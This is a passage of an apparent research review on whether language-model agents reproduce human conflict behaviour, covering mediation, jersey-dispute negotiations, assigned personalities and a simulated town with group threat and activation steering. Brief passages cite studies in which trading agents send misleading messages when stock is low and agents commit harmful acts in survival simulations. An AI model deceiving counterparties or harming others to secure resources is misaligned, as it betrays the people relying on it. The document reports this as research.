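The study's results are firmer as research on language-model agents. DeepSeek-V3 agents settled less often when the model had added another cause of conflict to the brief, and least often when that cause was misconduct. Instructions about style had a larger effect. In a sample of 100 disputes with an added resource conflict, mediation succeeded in 55 per cent when the parties had no assigned style, 90 per cent when they were told to collaborate and 1 per cent when they were told to compete. A company that uses such agents to negotiate should therefore expect a sentence about style in the prompt to affect the outcome more than the subject of the dispute does.

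The study also measured how well a mediator identifies the relevant law, by comparing the provisions it named with those that human experts had listed in the database. DeepSeek-V3 named 30 per cent of the experts' provisions, and 36 per cent when it could consult ten search results from a legal database. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B improved from 3 to 17 per cent. Searching helped all seven models tested, but even the best missed most of the provisions.

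The overall success rate of 82 per cent is harder to interpret. The disputes in the court database had all been settled, so the appropriate human figure for this sample is close to 100 per cent. *Alternative Dispute Resolution*, a page from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, reports a resolution rate of about 80 per cent for human mediations, but that figure is not limited to settled cases. There were also no runs without a mediator, so it is unclear how much the mediator contributed. Yun and colleagues made that comparison in 40 scenarios where simulated disputants had failed to agree in three attempts on their own. On average, the best mediator closed about a third of the remaining distance to full consensus.

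Experiments with human disputants would be needed to test whether people respond to misconduct or scarcity as these agents do. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), which uses a dispute between a buyer and a seller, shows that such experiments are feasible even with a mediator present.

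## Human and simulated disputants in the same quarrel

The dispute in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* comes from KODIS, a collection of text conversations in which people argue over a sports jersey. Researchers have since given language-model agents the same roles, which makes it possible to compare agents with people in the same dispute, a comparison AgentMediation lacked.

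### The disputed jersey

*KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) reports on 4,061 people recruited between November 2023 and June 2024 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each played a buyer or a seller. The buyer reads that they paid $75 for a replica of Kobe Bryant's last championship jersey, as a present for a terminally ill nephew, but received the jersey of a player they had never heard of. The seller reads that the website offered a Los Angeles Lakers jersey without naming a player, and that all sales were final. Each has posted a harsh review of the other. Because the two role texts describe the website differently, each side has reason to think the other is lying.

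The pair can negotiate over the refund, the two reviews and apologies. Beforehand, each participant divides 100 points among these goals according to how much each one matters to them. Participants earn $3.50 for taking part and up to $3 more, depending on how many of their own points they secure. If the dispute ends without agreement, the bonus is $0.70. After eight messages, either side can make a formal offer or walk away.

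Before the dispute, participants filled in questionnaires on honour, dignity, saving face and attitudes to risk. Afterwards they reported whether each side had expressed frustration, what they thought the other side wanted, and how they felt about the deal, the process, the other person and themselves. They came from more than 75 countries, but Americans were by far the largest group, with 826 pairs in which both people were American, compared with 148 British pairs, 135 Canadian, 96 Mexican and 84 South African. If no partner appeared within seven minutes, GPT-4 took the other role, but the comparisons with agents exclude those conversations.

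### Anger and escalation among people

According to the theory of moral emotions, a person who feels wronged becomes angry and wants to get back at the offender. A settlement rate records only how the dispute ended, but KODIS preserves the order of the messages, so researchers can see whether one person's anger came before the other's and whether mutual anger came before the talks failed.

To track anger through the conversations, Hale and colleagues had GPT-4o score every message from 0 to 1 for several emotions, taking the earlier messages into account. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) checked these scores against the participants' own reports. A conversation's average anger score correlated at 0.54 with the frustration participants reported, compared with 0.29 for an older emotion classifier. GPT-4o's scores also matched human raters'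 scores more closely than the older classifier's did.

Buyers usually started angrier than sellers. In disputes that ended with someone walking away, sellers replied to anger with anger, and buyers then became even angrier. In disputes that ended in agreement, sellers mostly stayed calm and the buyers' anger subsided. These sellers also showed more compassion at the start, and buyers responded with compassion.

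About 18 per cent of the disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with 3.5 per cent in a similar collection of conversations where people negotiated over camping supplies. Rakshit and colleagues found that the rate was 33 per cent in the quarter of disputes with the most reported frustration and 6 per cent in the quarter with the least.

This comes closer than an outcome count to testing moral emotions, but it leaves two gaps. First, the researchers observed anger but did not manipulate it. A seller who has already decided never to give a refund may both write angrily and walk away, without the anger causing the failure. Second, all participants read in their role texts that the other side has mistreated them, so the data cannot be used to test whether a greater wrong produces more anger. Some participants gave moral reasons for their goals. One wanted to keep a bad review online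 because "He's a crook and will defraud others", which shows concern for strangers as well as for oneself.

### A worked example: equal settlement rates, different anger

In an invented example, researchers record 100 disputes between people and 100 between agents. The buyer starts angrily in every dispute, and 80 disputes in each set end in agreement.

| | Seller returned the anger | Of these, settled | Seller stayed calm | Of these, settled | Settled overall |
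|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 33 (66%) | 50 | 47 (94%) | 80% |
| Agents | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) | 80% |

The people and the agents settle at the same rate, but they differ in how settlement relates to anger. When people answer anger with anger, their settlement rate is 28 points lower, as the theory of escalation predicts. The agents write angry messages far more often than the people do, but returned anger makes no difference to whether they settle. A study that compared only settlement rates would miss this difference.

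The human figures would support the theory, subject to the doubt about causation. The agents' figures would show that these agents do not escalate as the theory says people do. That would rule them out as substitutes for people in a study of escalation, but it would not be evidence against the theory, which is about people. Human figures like the agents' would be evidence against it, even with the same settlement rate.

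### Language, anger and strategy in 248 dialogues

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, made this kind of comparison between the 248 human dialogues that had complete personality data on both people and 250 disputes simulated with each of four models. Each agent received a KODIS role, a set of priorities and a personality described in adjectives. They drew the personalities so that the agents' traits had roughly the same distribution as the participants'.

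They compared the dialogues on several measures:

- Word use is how often speakers use words from categories such as power, politeness and money. One set of categories relates to dispute strategies and another to this kind of dispute in general.
- Entrainment is how closely the two speakers' language matches as they talk.
- The anger path is the sequence of anger scores over a dialogue. A method called dynamic time warping stretches two sequences to fit each other as well as possible and measures the difference that remains.
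- The amount of anger is the area under the curve of anger scores, with every dialogue scaled to the same length. It is roughly the average anger per message.
- Strategy is the mix of interests, rights and power in what people say. A buyer who mentions the sick nephew appeals to interests, a seller who cites the no-refunds policy appeals to rights, and anyone who threatens more bad reviews uses power. The full scheme also has labels for proposals, concessions, facts, procedure and optimism about a solution.

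For word use, the anger path and strategy, the published score is a gap between two average distances:

gap = |average distance between an agent dialogue and a human dialogue − average distance between two human dialogues|.

For entrainment and the amount of anger, the gap is the difference between the agents' average and the human average. A smaller gap means closer agreement. The last two rows of the table show ordinary values, not gaps.

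| Measure | Human baseline | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words about strategy | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| Words about disputes | 0.128 | 0.021 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| Entrainment | 0.311 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Anger path | 0.86 | 0.195 | 0.465 | 0.345 | 0.363 |
| Amount of anger | 0.286 | 0.183 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.367 |
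| Strategy | 0.127 | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.018 |
| Walk-away rate | 13% | 22% | 18% | 53% | 0% |
| Average rounds | 5.5 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 7.3 |

All the gaps between the agents and people were statistically significant. The agents came closest to people in entrainment, and GPT-4.1 had the most human-like anger. Claude's mix of strategies was much closer to the human mix than any other model's.

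The agents were also angrier than the people. Adding the gaps to the human average gives about 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.65 for Claude, which is more than twice the human figure. Yet none of the Claude disputes ended in a walk-away. In one Claude dialogue printed by Kwon and colleagues, both sides score at least 0.89 for anger in the first four messages and then reach a deal. This resembles the behavior of the agents in the worked example, but Kwon and colleagues do not report whether returned anger predicted walk-aways within each model's dialogues, which would be needed to confirm the resemblance.

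A simulated outcome that matches the human one can be misleading. GPT-4.1-mini's walk-away rate of 18 per cent equals the rate that Hale and colleagues report for KODIS as a whole, but its anger path was the least human-like of the four models.

#### How far to trust the anger scores

Some of the excess anger may come from the classifier used to measure it. Kwon and colleagues did not use the GPT-4o method that Rakshit and colleagues had checked, and they do not report checking their own classifier against human ratings. In the printed dialogue, it gives an anger score of 0.83 to a message that begins "I understand we both feel hurt" and offers to remove a review in return for an apology. Most readers would probably find that message conciliatory. If agents name their grievances more explicitly than people do, such a classifier will overstate the agents' anger.

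Language models do not generally seem more quarrelsome than people. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that simulated conversations contained fewer words of disagreement and negation than human ones. The insults and sick child in the jersey scenario may bring out anger that the models otherwise rarely express.

The gap formula has a weakness too, because it can give zero even when no agent dialogue resembles any human one. Suppose half of all human dialogues have an anger score of 0 and the other half a score of 1. Two human dialogues picked at random then differ by 0.5 on average. If every agent dialogue scores 0.5, it also differs from every human dialogue by 0.5, so the gap is zero. This is a practical concern because Kwon and colleagues found that anger varied less among agents than among people.

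The strategy labels have better support, but the check on them was lenient. Three annotators disagreed too much when they labelled 25 human conversations from scratch, so they instead judged whether labels from GPT-4o were correct. People agree more easily when they judge a suggested label than when they choose one themselves. GPT-4.1, which labelled the full set, reached 81 per cent accuracy against the labels from this check.

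### Assigned personality and human personality

Matching the distribution of traits is useful only if a trait has the same effect in an agent as in a person. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, using the same 248 human dialogues. They simulated 500 disputes with GPT-4o mini and 250 each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

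The traits are the "Big Five" of personality psychology: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions) and openness to experience. Each agent's prompt contained 15 adjectives, three for each trait, with "very" or "a bit" to show the strength. For each behaviour *Y*, the researchers fitted a regression on the speaker's own traits, the partner's traits and the speaker's role:

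Y = β₀ + Σ βⱼ(own trait j) + Σ γⱼ(partner's trait j) + δ(role).

The researchers used a logistic version for yes-or-no outcomes. Three of the behaviours are outcomes: the final score out of 100, accepting an offer, and staying in the talks. The rest come from the strategy labels, which they grouped into cooperative remarks (such as proposals and concessions), competitive remarks (rights and power) and others. Reciprocity is how often a speaker answers the partner's cooperative or competitive remarks with the same kind. Escalation is a competitive reply to a non-competitive remark, and de-escalation is the reverse.

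The table lists every statistically significant trait effect.

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | None | Own extraversion 1.67; own agreeableness −4.38 | Own agreeableness −2.50; partner's extraversion −1.42; partner's agreeableness 3.05 | Own agreeableness −4.48; own conscientiousness 1.72; own openness 1.94 |
| Accepting an offer | Own neuroticism −0.26; partner's neuroticism 0.27 | None | Own extraversion −0.17; partner's extraversion 0.17 | None |
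| Staying in the talks | None | Own openness −0.18; partner's openness 0.18 | Nobody walked away | Own neuroticism −0.18; partner's neuroticism 0.18 |
| Share of cooperative remarks | None | Partner's extraversion 0.49 | None | None |
| Share of competitive remarks | Own extraversion 1.74; partner's extraversion 1.80; partner's conscientiousness −1.77 | Own extraversion 0.95; own neuroticism 0.88; partner's extraversion 1.01; partner's neuroticism 0.89 | None | Own extraversion 1.07; partner's extraversion 1.09 |
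| Cooperative reciprocity | Own openness 4.02; partner's conscientiousness −4.98 | Own agreeableness 1.10; partner's extraversion −0.89 | None | Own extraversion 3.08; own agreeableness 1.51 |
| Competitive reciprocity | None | Own extraversion 1.40; own agreeableness −1.46; own neuroticism 1.41; partner's conscientiousness −1.41 | None | None |
| Escalation | None | Own agreeableness −1.37; partner's extraversion 1.56 | Own agreeableness −2.45; own neuroticism 1.02 | None |
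| De-escalation | None | Own agreeableness 1.83 | None | Own extraversion 4.13; partner's extraversion 2.85 |

Agents and people differed most clearly on agreeableness. Agreeable agents got worse deals with all three models, but no trait predicted people's scores. The human estimate for agreeableness is 0.69 (p = 0.679), which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −2.6 to 4.0. If the trait scales are comparable, the estimates for GPT-4o mini and Gemini lie well outside that range, and Claude's lies just inside it. Extraversion, by contrast, went with more competitive remarks both among people and in two of the models.

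Kwon and colleagues conclude that we should not assume agents with assigned personalities behave like people with those personalities. The evidence supports this caution, but the human data are a weak standard. Ten trait effects on each of nine behaviours make 90 estimates, of which four or five should reach the 5 per cent level by chance. In the human data, seven did. The two effects of neuroticism on accepting offers are also largely one finding counted twice, because when one person in a pair accepts an offer, the other does not. Where both a model and the human data show no effect, the cause may be too little data.

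Some features of the prompts could have shaped the agents' behaviour. The researchers told agents to offer a trade-off whenever they rejected an offer, and to negotiate over at least three issues. They also based the weight each agent gave to an apology on its agreeableness, using a relationship found in the human data, so this trait affected an agent's goals as well as its manner.

#### Role and timing

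Role had stronger effects than personality, and the agents reproduced a human difference between buyers and sellers. In all four groups, sellers answered competitive remarks in kind more often than buyers did, by about 17 percentage points among people, 27 with GPT-4o mini, 26 with Claude and 16 with Gemini. These differences are twice the coefficients because the researchers coded buyers as −1 and sellers as 1.

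Only some of the models reproduced the human result, in which buyers outscored sellers by about 6 points. Buyers also outscored sellers by 11 points with Gemini and by 24 with Claude, but sellers outscored buyers by 34 with GPT-4o mini.

The order of events also differed. People began by arguing over the facts, then moved on to needs, proposals and concessions. Agents mostly began with proposals and made concessions earlier, though Claude came closer to the human pattern. The early proposals may be partly due to the instruction to offer trade-offs. GPT-4o mini escalated readily, while Claude rarely did.

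### Newer models and other negotiations

Newer models have superseded all those in the two KODIS comparisons. More recent studies with human data cover other kinds of negotiation, and none of those discussed below compares anger in agent pairs and human pairs turn by turn.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one task, 23 pairs of business students negotiated a job offer with several terms, and each model negotiated the same offer with a copy of itself 20 times. The students achieved on average 87 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain. GPT-5 achieved 96 per cent, GPT-5.2 92 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 80 per cent, though the difference between GPT-5.2 and the students was not significant. With added routines for planning and for tracking the other side's preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 90 per cent and no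 model did significantly worse than the students. These models can negotiate as well as trained people, but a model that finds better deals than people do is a poor stand-in for them, because a simulated participant should also make the mistakes that people make.

Similar results can also come from different behaviour. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three for real money, then repeated the games with agents running on two models that are now old. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of the possible gain and agents up to 62 per cent. The GPT-4o agents made generous offers that other agents usually accepted, while people made offers that looked fairer but were refused more often.

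*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026) tested twelve models and also found that any resemblance between agents and people was at the start of a game, not in how behaviour developed. In one repeated game, people gradually give less of their money, but ten of eleven models failed to reproduce the decline. A simple formula, in which players cooperate if others do, reproduced it. Escalation is also a change over time, so these results give reason to doubt that newer models have solved the problem, though the games involve no insults or grievances.

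Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, are more optimistic about using agents in negotiation research, though they describe the evidence on agents' similarity to people as mixed. They argue that agents can keep up an assigned personality even when the other side is hostile, whereas people drift. This stability is useful for studying the effect of a fixed manner, but a study of escalation needs to explain the drift. They also cite a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, in which warmer agents did consistently better, whereas agreeable agents did worse in the KODIS simulations. Warmth and agreeableness are not identical, but the contrast suggests that even among agents the effect of a friendly personality depends on the task and the prompt.

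The effect of emotion can also depend on role. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), where agents with assigned emotions haggled over prices, the buyer's emotion mainly affected whether the talks ended in a deal, a refusal or a deadlock, while the seller's mainly affected the concessions. In the human jersey disputes, by contrast, agreements differed from walk-aways in how the seller responded to anger.

The newest human data on the jersey dispute come from *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, in which 164 people played the seller against a buyer run by GPT-4o. The researchers used an artificial buyer because many human buyers show no anger, and they wanted disputes that needed a mediator. An AI mediator reduced negative emotion more than an inexperienced human mediator did. Because each dispute paired a person with an agent, the study can't show whether two agents quarrel like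 two people. But researchers can set an agent's anger and observe how a real person reacts, so this design could supply the manipulation of anger that KODIS lacks.

### Paid role-players and real disputants

The people in KODIS were playing roles too. The jersey purchase and the nephew were invented, and buyers read in the scenario that they knew the seller was lying. The two sides were anonymous strangers who would never meet again, and walking away cost them at most a few dollars. Hale and colleagues warn against generalizing from a single artificial scenario. Even if an agent matched these paid role-players perfectly, researchers would still have to show that it resembled a customer who had lost money.

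Human disputants also vary too much to provide a single standard for comparison. Hale and colleagues trained a model on American disputes to predict participants' satisfaction from the emotions in their messages. It explained 24 per cent of the variation in satisfaction in other American disputes but only 5 per cent in disputes between South Africans. It is unclear from the data whether GPT-4o identifies South Africans' emotions less accurately or anger plays a different role in their disputes. The choice of human sample also affects which model looks most human, because the walk-away rate was 13 per cent in the 248 dialogues used to judge the agents and 18 per cent in the whole collection.

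Evidence from real disputes supports the main finding about anger. Friedman, Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution*, studied disputes that went through online mediation. Expressing anger lowered the settlement rate, partly because it provoked an angry reply, the same sequence as in KODIS. However, anger from the person who filed the complaint did not hinder settlement when the other party was especially vulnerable. Role-players with a three-dollar bonus at stake are hardly vulnerable in that way, so the jersey dispute is a poor setting to look for this exception, whether people or agents play the parts.

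## A simulated town in which two groups feel threatened

Abdurahman and colleagues (2025) simulated a town whose residents belong to two groups. This let them test a theory about groups, which AgentMediation and KODIS could not do because their disputants argued as individuals. In some runs, the prompts told the agents that they felt the other group threatened their income and safety. In other runs, the prompts said that they felt it threatened their values. The researchers counted hostile acts over three simulated days. Both kinds of threat increased hostility, and the threat to income and safety had the larger effect. Abdurahman and colleagues call this a causal account of conflict driven by threat. They also examined the model's internal calculations to check that the prompts had taken effect.

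### Two kinds of threat

Walter Stephan and his colleagues developed integrated threat theory, which builds on realistic group conflict theory. *Testing Intergroup Threat Theory* (Makashvili, Vardanashvili and Javakhishvili, 2018) describes the two types of threat in its current version. A realistic threat endangers a group's political, economic or physical well-being, such as its jobs, land, health or security. A symbolic threat endangers its values, traditions or morals. The intervening variable is perceived threat, which need not match the facts. In a German study the paper cites, people's attitudes to immigrants depended on how many immigrants they thought there were, not on the actual number.

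People who perceive more threat from a group tend to dislike it more. Riek, Mania and Gaertner (2006) found this pattern when they combined the results of 95 samples in *Intergroup threat and outgroup attitudes*, but they complained that few of the studies were experiments. The two threats often occur together in surveys, which makes their effects hard to separate. Makashvili and colleagues add that some questionnaire items may measure prejudice instead of threat. For example, someone who agrees that a minority has more economic power than it deserves may simply dislike the minority.

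### The town and its treatments

Abdurahman and colleagues adapted a program by Park and colleagues in which 25 agents live in a small town. Each agent has a memory and a persona, such as a café owner, a pharmacist or a student. The program advances in steps of ten simulated seconds.

The researchers divided the agents at random into groups of 12 and 13. In the prompt, they told each agent only that it belonged to one group and that another group existed, so these were minimal groups. They then added four statements, two about realistic threat and two about symbolic threat, to every agent's memory and to the prompts for its decisions. If a town had realistic threat, its agents read that they strongly felt economically and physically threatened by the other group, and if not, they read that they did not feel this. The statements about symbolic threat, which concerned values and traditions,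 worked the same way.

This gave four conditions: no threat, realistic threat only, symbolic threat only, and both. The researchers ran each condition ten times and recorded more than 527,000 actions in all. A second language model, Mistral-Large, judged whether each action was hostile towards the other group. In one hostile act, an agent arrived late to a discussion, interrupted it and shouted about a plan to dismantle Group B.

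Agents in the comparison condition read repeatedly that the other group did not threaten them, so the condition is not neutral. The estimated effects combine any increase in hostility from telling agents that there is a threat with any decrease from telling them that there is none.

### What the estimates mean

The researchers analysed the rate of hostile acts per hour with a regression on a logarithmic scale:

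log(expected hostile acts ÷ all acts) = constant + 0.33*R* + 0.16*S* − 0.15(*R* × *S*) − 0.46*C* + other terms.

*R* and *S* stand for realistic and symbolic threat, and *C* is the rate of non-hostile contact with the other group in the previous hour. Each one-unit increase in a variable with coefficient *b* multiplies the expected rate by *e*ᵇ. The negative interaction, −0.15, means that the two threats together produced less hostility than their separate effects would suggest.

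The size of the effects depends on whether the absence and presence of a threat are coded as 0 and 1, a change of one unit, or as −1 and 1, a change of two. The published standard errors suggest −1 and 1, because they are 0.06 for both threats and for their interaction, and coding with 0 and 1 would give the interaction a larger standard error. The table shows the rate of hostile acts under each coding as a multiple of the rate without threat.

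| Condition | Coded 0 and 1 | Coded −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic threat only | 1.17 | 1.86 |
| Realistic threat only | 1.39 | 2.61 |
| Both threats | 1.40 | 2.66 |

Under either coding, realistic threat had the larger effect, and adding symbolic threat to it made almost no difference. Each additional unit of contact in the previous hour was associated with a 37 per cent lower rate (*e*^−0.46 ≈ 0.63). The unit is probably one standard deviation.

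Hostile acts were rare. The same regression for whole towns has a constant of −6.96, which means that about one act in a thousand was hostile. Hostility also varied far more between individual agents than between conditions. Across agents, the correlation between realistic threat and the average rate of hostile acts was only 0.05, so knowing whether an agent's prompts mentioned a realistic threat would hardly help predict how hostile it was.

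### The path through in-group bias

Unlike Chen and colleagues in their mediation study, Abdurahman and colleagues also measured an intervening variable, in-group bias. At intervals, they used the program to copy an agent's current state and ask the copy whether members of its own group were more moral, trustworthy, competent and kind than members of the other. They scored the agent's bias from the answers. Because they questioned only the copy, the questions could not influence the agent's later behaviour.

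The researchers then estimated how much of each threat's effect passed through this bias. They multiplied the effect of the threat on bias by the effect of bias on hostile acts an hour later:

- For realistic threat, 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.07, with a further direct effect of 0.17.
- For symbolic threat, 0.38 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09, with a direct effect of zero.

They conclude that symbolic threat works entirely through in-group bias, while realistic threat also has a more direct effect. The first conclusion is too strong. The 95 per cent interval for the direct effect of symbolic threat runs from −0.21 to 0.21, so the direct effect could be twice as large as the effect through bias.

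The experiment varied the threats but not the bias, so the link from bias to hostility is a correlation over time. Agents that had committed more hostile acts also showed slightly more bias an hour later, so hostility may also increase bias. Yujiao Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, also notes that this simulation does not separate the effect of a group label from the effect of the agents' shared history.

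Hateful language did not seem to be part of the path from threat to hostile acts. Realistic threat increased it sharply (0.98) and symbolic threat less so (0.46), but hateful language in one hour did not predict hostile acts in the next. Abdurahman and colleagues infer that it expresses a sense of threat without escalating the conflict. However, hourly totals are a crude measure of escalation and would miss exchanges like those in the jersey disputes, where people answered anger with anger within a few messages.

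### Segregation and group size

In another 160 simulations, the researchers also varied where the groups lived and how large they were. In segregated towns, members of a group lived near one another. In unequal towns, one group had 20 members and the other had 5. The prompts mentioned neither feature, so segregation and group size could affect agents only through whom they met and what happened. Realistic threat again had a larger effect on hostile acts than symbolic threat (0.28 versus 0.13).

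Abdurahman and colleagues report that segregation reduced hostility overall (−0.95) but concentrated it in majority groups, citing an effect of 0.51 for majority status and an interaction of 1.03 with segregation. But those estimates come from a regression on the total number of hostile acts in each town and hour, which doesn't show which group committed them. The regression on individual agents could show this, but in it neither segregation, group size nor their interaction had a significant effect. The claim about majorities is therefore much less well supported than the main result.

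### Looking for threat inside the model

To check whether the treatment had worked, the researchers first asked copies of the agents how threatened they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. Copies told that there was a threat averaged about 7, and those told that there was none averaged about 1. The agents may have just repeated the prompt, so their answers are weak evidence of anything more.

They therefore looked at the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Each layer of the model reads from and adds to a running list of such numbers, called the residual stream. The researchers looked for patterns in it that distinguish threatening texts from harmless ones:

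1. They wrote short scenes that did or did not contain a threat. In one realistic threat, people from another group block a subway entrance. In its harmless counterpart, commuters from another community offer to escort the reader's group at night.
2. They ran 120 scenes of each kind through the model and recorded the activations at the last word fragment of each scene.
3. They subtracted the average for the harmless scenes from the average for the threatening ones. The result, rescaled to length 1, is a direction: **v** = (**m**₁ − **m**₀) ÷ ‖**m**₁ − **m**₀‖, where **m**₁ and **m**₀ are the two averages.
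4. They scored other texts by how far their activations **h** lay along this direction, using the product **v** · **h**.

New threatening scenes scored 2.9 standard deviations higher than new harmless ones for realistic threat and 1.25 higher for symbolic threat. The statements used in the town also scored as intended. Those asserting a realistic threat scored 3.45 standard deviations higher than those denying both threats, and the corresponding difference for symbolic threat was 2.91.

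The researchers found a direction for hostility in a similar way. They gave the model everyday encounters with a member of the other group, told it to respond with or without hostility, and compared the activations.

Then they intervened. In activation steering, a researcher adds a direction to the activations while the model writes, or subtracts it:

**h**′ = **h** ± *α***v**,

where *α* sets the strength. The researchers did this in a few upper layers, with new encounters and no mention of threat in the prompt. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 (friendly) through 2 (neutral) and 3 (mildly hostile) to 5 (extremely hostile).

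| Direction | Subtracted (*α* = 2) | No steering | Added (*α* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 1.40 | 1.63 | 4.44 |
| Realistic threat | 1.29 | 1.31 | 1.59 |
| Symbolic threat | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.70 |

Adding the hostility direction drastically changed the model's answers. Asked how to deal with someone talking during a film, the model normally suggested a polite request, but with steering it suggested using a taser. This confirms that the direction affects behaviour, but it does not connect threat to hostility, because the researchers had derived the direction by telling the model to be hostile. Adding the threat directions, which does test that connection, raised the ratings by a statistically significant amount, but the average response remained between friendly and neutral.

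This is a better manipulation check than an agent's own report. The model processes the two kinds of threat differently, and the treatment changes its activations in the expected way. However, the internal measures do not explain why realistic threat produced more hostile acts than symbolic threat in the town. Steering towards symbolic threat raised the ratings slightly more than steering towards realistic threat. Treatment statements asserting symbolic threat also moved the activations further towards hostility (6.38 standard deviations above no threat) than those asserting realistic threat (3.89).

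Even a perfect match between activations and behaviour would describe how Mistral's model produces hostile text, not how people become hostile.

### From competition to a feeling of threat

Abdurahman and colleagues told the agents that they felt threatened, but did not make the groups compete. Neither group lost jobs to the other, or won a prize at its expense as the boys at Robbers Cave did. Some agents still wrote as if the competition were real, and one warned that the other group was "taking our homes". The simulation therefore assumes the step from competition to perceived threat, which is the step that realistic group conflict theory mainly has to explain.

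Human experiments can include that step. Makashvili and colleagues gave 611 students in Georgia a newspaper-style article about the "Abirians", an invented people. In the realistic-threat version, the United Nations planned to settle them in Georgia, where they would compete for jobs and might spread disease. The symbolic-threat version described their unfamiliar religion and values, and a third version was neutral. The students then said whether they would accept an Abirian as a spouse, a boss or their child's teacher. Average rejection, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.39 after the realistic threat, 3.47 after the symbolic threat and 2.82 after the neutral article. The scores for the two threats did not differ significantly.

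The students learned about a situation and had to decide for themselves whether it was threatening. Their reactions varied, with symbolic threat having a larger effect on more religious students. The agents could not judge the threat for themselves or differ in how strongly they felt it, because every agent in a threatened town had the feeling at full strength for three days. The Georgian study did not measure perceived threat separately, so it also leaves some doubt about the intervening variable, but it does test whether news of competition produces prejudice.

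Prejudice may also cause people to perceive threat. Wellesley College's *Study Reveals Latest Evidence That Prejudice Causes the Perception of Threat* reports on experiments by the psychologist Angela Bahns with 325 people. She showed them the names of unfamiliar countries alongside pleasant or unpleasant words and images. Participants later judged immigrants from the countries with unpleasant associations to be a greater threat to American jobs, safety and values. In *Feelings Tell Us Friend or Foe*, Bahns contrasts this with integrated threat theory, which assumes that threat causes prejudice. A simulation that fixes perceived threat in the prompt cannot show whether prejudice affects it.

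The "realistic" threat treatment combined economic threat with physical danger, so the extra hostility could come entirely from the danger. The combination is a fair test of integrated threat theory, because that theory counts both as realistic and the researchers took their wording from established questionnaires. It is a poor test of realistic group conflict theory, because people may attack someone they fear without competing with them for anything. People can also tell the two threats apart. In research on German attitudes to refugees, Rohmann and colleagues identified six types of threat, including financial strain and criminal acts as separate types.

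Simulations can build scarcity into the environment instead. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) compared agents under scarce, moderate and abundant resources. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tracked trading agents' stock and found that the odds of misleading or otherwise improper messages were 58 per cent higher when stock was low. With a different model judging the messages, the increase was 31 or 36 per cent and no longer statistically significant. Researchers could give two groups in a simulated town too few jobs to share and see whether the agents come to feel threatened. Preferably, more than one model or some human readers would judge the hostile acts.

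### Friendly contact and agreement with human results

The estimate for contact, −0.46, is the largest of the four, and Abdurahman and colleagues recommend creating opportunities for safe contact between groups. But the agents chose whom to meet, so contact may predict less hostility without causing it. For example, a sociable café owner may talk to everyone and rarely attack anyone. The regression reduces this problem by controlling for lasting differences between agents and for hostility in the previous hour. It does not rule out temporary influences, such as a festive plan in an agent's memory, that make the agent friendlier now and less hostile later.

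Research on people often has the same weakness. *intergroup contact is reliably associated with reduced prejudice* (2023) combined 34 correlational studies to test whether contact still helps when people feel threatened or discriminated against. Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues note that earlier reviews treated people's choice of whom to meet as a threat to validity. In a simulation, researchers could easily assign contact by sending randomly chosen agents to the same café each morning.

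In *The Effects of Feeling Threatened on Attitudes Toward Immigrants*, Stephan, Renfro and colleagues (2005) told students that an immigrant group posed realistic threats, symbolic threats, both or neither. Students who were told it posed both had the most negative attitudes toward the group. In the simulated town, in-group bias was also highest under both threats, but hostile acts were hardly more frequent than under realistic threat alone. The students reported attitudes, not actions, so the study cannot confirm or contradict the simulation's result for hostile acts.

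### A model chosen because it can be hostile

The agents ran on Mistral Small, a fairly small open-weight model. In preliminary tests with larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, the agents showed no hostility or the models refused to write it. Abdurahman and colleagues chose Mistral Small because it had fewer such restrictions.

This choice makes sense because a model that never writes a hostile act will have a rate of zero in every condition, whatever the treatment. But the researchers selected the model for its overall willingness to be hostile, which does not guarantee that threat will make it more hostile.

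The choice of Mistral nevertheless limits the conclusion. With GPT-4o, the same town would have shown no effect of threat, and the researchers would have attributed that to the model's training, probably correctly, rather than counting it against the theory. But Mistral's tendency to produce hostile responses is also a product of training, and without human data we cannot tell which model's response to threat is closer to that of people. The study therefore supports only the claim that threat statements increase hostility in agents that run on Mistral.

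Other simulations suggest that results depend heavily on the choice of model. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, harmful acts ranged from almost none to 36 per run depending on the model, even when resources were plentiful. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), in which agents gathered energy on a grid, also found that patterns of sharing and attacking varied between models. Chen reports that models differ greatly in how much their agents favour their own group.

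### The researchers' defence

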